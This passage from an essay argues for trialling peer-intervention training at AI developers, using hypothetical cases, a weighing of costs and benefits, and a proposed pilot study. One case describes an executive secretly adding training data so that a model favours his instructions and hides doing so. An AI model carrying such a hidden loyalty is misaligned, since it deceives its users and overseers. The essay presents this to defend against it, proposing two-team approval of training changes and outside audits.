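Even a good rule protects some people less than others. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) cites research in which money worries, insecure immigration status and the fear of being sidelined kept engineers from pressing ethical concerns. It also notes that advocates may sometimes be safer if their work is less visible, so a company that copies Baltimore's medal should ask people before awarding it to them. Many employees would rather have a guarantee that, if they object, they will keep their salary, stock and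 visa sponsorship while the company reviews the dispute.

ABLE's rule that agencies investigate apparent failures to intervene is the hardest part to copy. After a bad launch, a company could ask who knew about the problem, who could have objected and what stopped them. But if employees expect punishment, they may avoid putting doubts in writing or learning too much about other teams' work. The company should discipline only people who knew that someone was breaking a clear rule and had a safe way to object. For everyone else, it should find out why they stayed silent and fix the cause.

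### A skipped test and a hidden loyalty

Suppose it is Monday and Mehta's team lead, Brandt, wants to launch a model on Friday. The company's safety framework requires a test of whether the model can help someone break into computer systems, and Mehta can't finish the test before the following Wednesday.

An executive at another company privately asks an engineer named Novak to add some confidential examples to a model's training data, calling it a security feature. Novak notices that the examples would teach the model to favor the executive's instructions over everyone else's and to hide that it does this.

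| PACT step | Mehta and the skipped test | Novak and the hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Does the framework let us launch before this test is done?" | "What is this for, and who else has approved it?" |
| Alert | "It doesn't, and we've told the public that we run this test first." | "This would make the model work for you in secret." |
| Challenge | "I won't sign a report that says we tested it. Move the launch, or ask for an exception today." | "I won't do this. Drop it now." |
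| Take action | Withhold her signature and ask someone with authority to pause the launch | Stay out of the work, get legal advice and go to the board or a regulator |

Mehta's first question could settle the matter if Brandt knows that another team has tested a nearly identical version and that the framework allows them to rely on that team's result. She would then have lost five minutes. But Brandt says they can finish the test after the launch, and when Mehta objects, he tells her the director really wants to launch on Friday.

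Now Mehta knows that Brandt is afraid of the director, so she offers to go with him and explain the delay herself. Many such disputes could end here, with a later date or more computers to run the test faster. If Brandt still refuses, she puts her challenge in writing and declines to sign.

If the director finds someone else to sign, Mehta has no steps left. A police officer can pull a colleague away, but she has no accepted equivalent. Her company could create one by letting anyone responsible for a required test pause a launch for 48 hours. Someone who doesn't answer to the product's managers would then decide whether the launch goes ahead and explain the decision in writing. Limiting the pause to required tests would keep engineers from using it to veto any decision they dislike.

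Novak should probably begin with a question too, because companies have legitimate reasons to train models on confidential material. If the executive answers that nobody else has approved it and nobody should know, she should not press him further. An alert or a challenge would warn him, and he could take her off the project, cut off her access to the records and give the job to someone more obliging or to an AI agent. Diaz gets closer to stopping the harm each time she becomes firmer with her sergeant, but Novak may lose her only chance to intervene if she does the same.

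She can best use PACT with her peers. If the executive has asked another engineer to check the change, she can tell that person what it does and urge him not to approve it. Darley and Latané's formula shows why the number of people matters. If each engineer has a 30 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does so is 30 percent for a plot that needs one engineer and 83 percent for a plot that needs five (1 − 0.7⁵). The real odds would be lower, because the executive would choose people he expected to comply.

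A company can keep that number high by requiring people from two separate teams to approve every change to a model's training, including changes by executives and AI agents. Outside auditors could also test the finished model for hidden behavior. Novak would then have someone to warn, and the executive would have to deceive or recruit more people.

Aronie and Lopez write that EPIC's designers meant it "for the rest of us", people who are neither angels nor devils. Brandt fits that description, but the executive doesn't, and the people who would normally discipline wrongdoers may work for him.

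### The case for trying it

An eight-hour course for 1,000 employees would take 8,000 working hours, or about four people's working time for a year. That would be cheap compared with training a single model, which Brookings estimates costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Since many employees already know how to disagree in meetings, a company could probably shorten the course and spend most of it on practice.

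Catching a mistake early is also much easier than repairing it later. Before a launch, a team can run the missing test or correct a report. After the launch, customers depend on the model and managers have defended it in public. If the company has released the model for download, nobody can recall every copy.

The best argument for using the police model at AI developers is that it could build shared norms. An engineer is more likely to object if she expects her colleagues to back her, and a course that the whole team takes together can show her that they might. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes high reliability as a kind of culture, worth building where one failure in a complex system could be catastrophic.

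A recent resignation shows how one person's objection can prompt another's. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. But agreeing with a colleague who has left is different from stopping one who is about to do something wrong, and Coxon had to give up his job to start the exchange.

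### The case against

Studies of police have not shown that the training changes conduct. That is a good reason not to require it across the AI industry, but a weaker reason not to try it, because AI companies could measure the results better than police departments have. Much of their work leaves a written record, and they can rehearse a launch decision far more realistically than a police department can rehearse stopping an officer from beating someone.

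A more serious objection is that a program could give false reassurance. A company could advertise its employees' courage while weakening its safety rules, or encourage them to settle every problem among themselves instead of going to a regulator. Some companies may not be ready to run such a program honestly. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

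A company can reduce this risk by keeping outside reporting channels open and letting independent researchers publish what they find. It should also never count the course among the safeguards that justify releasing a model. Security experts interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) responded to Coxon's resignation by calling for tighter oversight. Peer intervention can't replace that oversight, and a company that offered it as a substitute would be better off without the course.

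Employees will also make mistakes. An engineer who knows only some of the facts may delay a safe model, and the skin-cancer example shows that delay can also lead to deaths. PACT limits the damage by starting with a question when time allows, and the 48-hour pause limits it further. But if staff raise many more mistaken objections after training, managers will stop listening to the good ones, so any trial has to count both good and mistaken objections.

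On balance, AI companies have enough reason to test peer intervention on launch decisions and safety reports, but not enough to rely on it, especially as a check on their own leaders.

### A pilot that could fail

Surveys alone wouldn't show whether the training works. Kelts describes an "affirmation illusion" in which students repeat their professor's moral judgments in class without changing their minds. Employees could likewise give the survey answers they think their company wants, so researchers should watch what teams do.

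They could recruit 84 teams that build or test models, from one large company or several, and randomly assign half to a one-day peer-intervention course with ten minutes of practice every month. The other half would spend the same time on ordinary AI ethics training. Whole teams would train together, and their managers would have to attend. Every team would have the same 48-hour pause and the same protection from retaliation, so that any difference between the groups would come from the training.

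Over the next six months, each team would go through three staged launch reviews in random order. Employees would agree beforehand to take part in unannounced drills, and researchers would explain each drill as soon as it ended.

| Drill | What the team sees | What researchers hope to see |
|---|---|---|
| A peer's shortcut | A colleague proposes to launch without a required test | Someone objects before the team approves the launch |
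| A superior's shortcut | A director, working with the researchers, proposes the same thing | Someone objects and persists after the first refusal |
| A valid exception | A test is missing, but the rules allow it | Someone asks, hears the reason and lets the launch proceed |

Reviewers who didn't know which course a team had taken would score the recordings. They would note who spoke first, how firm that person became, whether anyone joined in and whether the launch stopped. Teams' responses to the valid exception would show whether the course had made people better at spotting problems or merely quicker to object.

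The researchers should specify in advance that the main outcome is whether anyone persists in opposing the director. If that happened in 40 percent of the ordinary teams and 70 percent of the trained ones, a trial with 42 teams in each group would have about an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference. A rise from 40 to 55 percent would still be worthwhile, but detecting it would take about 173 teams in each group, so several companies would probably have to cooperate.

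Some employees will guess that they are in a drill and act more bravely than usual. Both groups would have the same chance to guess, but the results could still overstate how bravely people would act during a real launch. Reviewers should therefore also read real launch documents, with names and training records removed, to count how often staff questioned a missing result and record what happened next. They should repeat the director drill a year later, since the effects of other bystander courses seem to fade.

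Outside researchers should also compare, over time, the pay, ratings and assignments of people who objected in drills and real reviews with those of teammates who kept quiet. There may be too few objectors to detect subtle retaliation, but if objectors repeatedly lost projects, that would be reason enough to stop the pilot.

Before the study starts, the companies should agree that the researchers can publish the results without company approval. If trained teams are no more likely than untrained teams to keep objecting when a director wants to skip a test, the companies should drop the course and spend the money on independent reviewers who can delay a launch.
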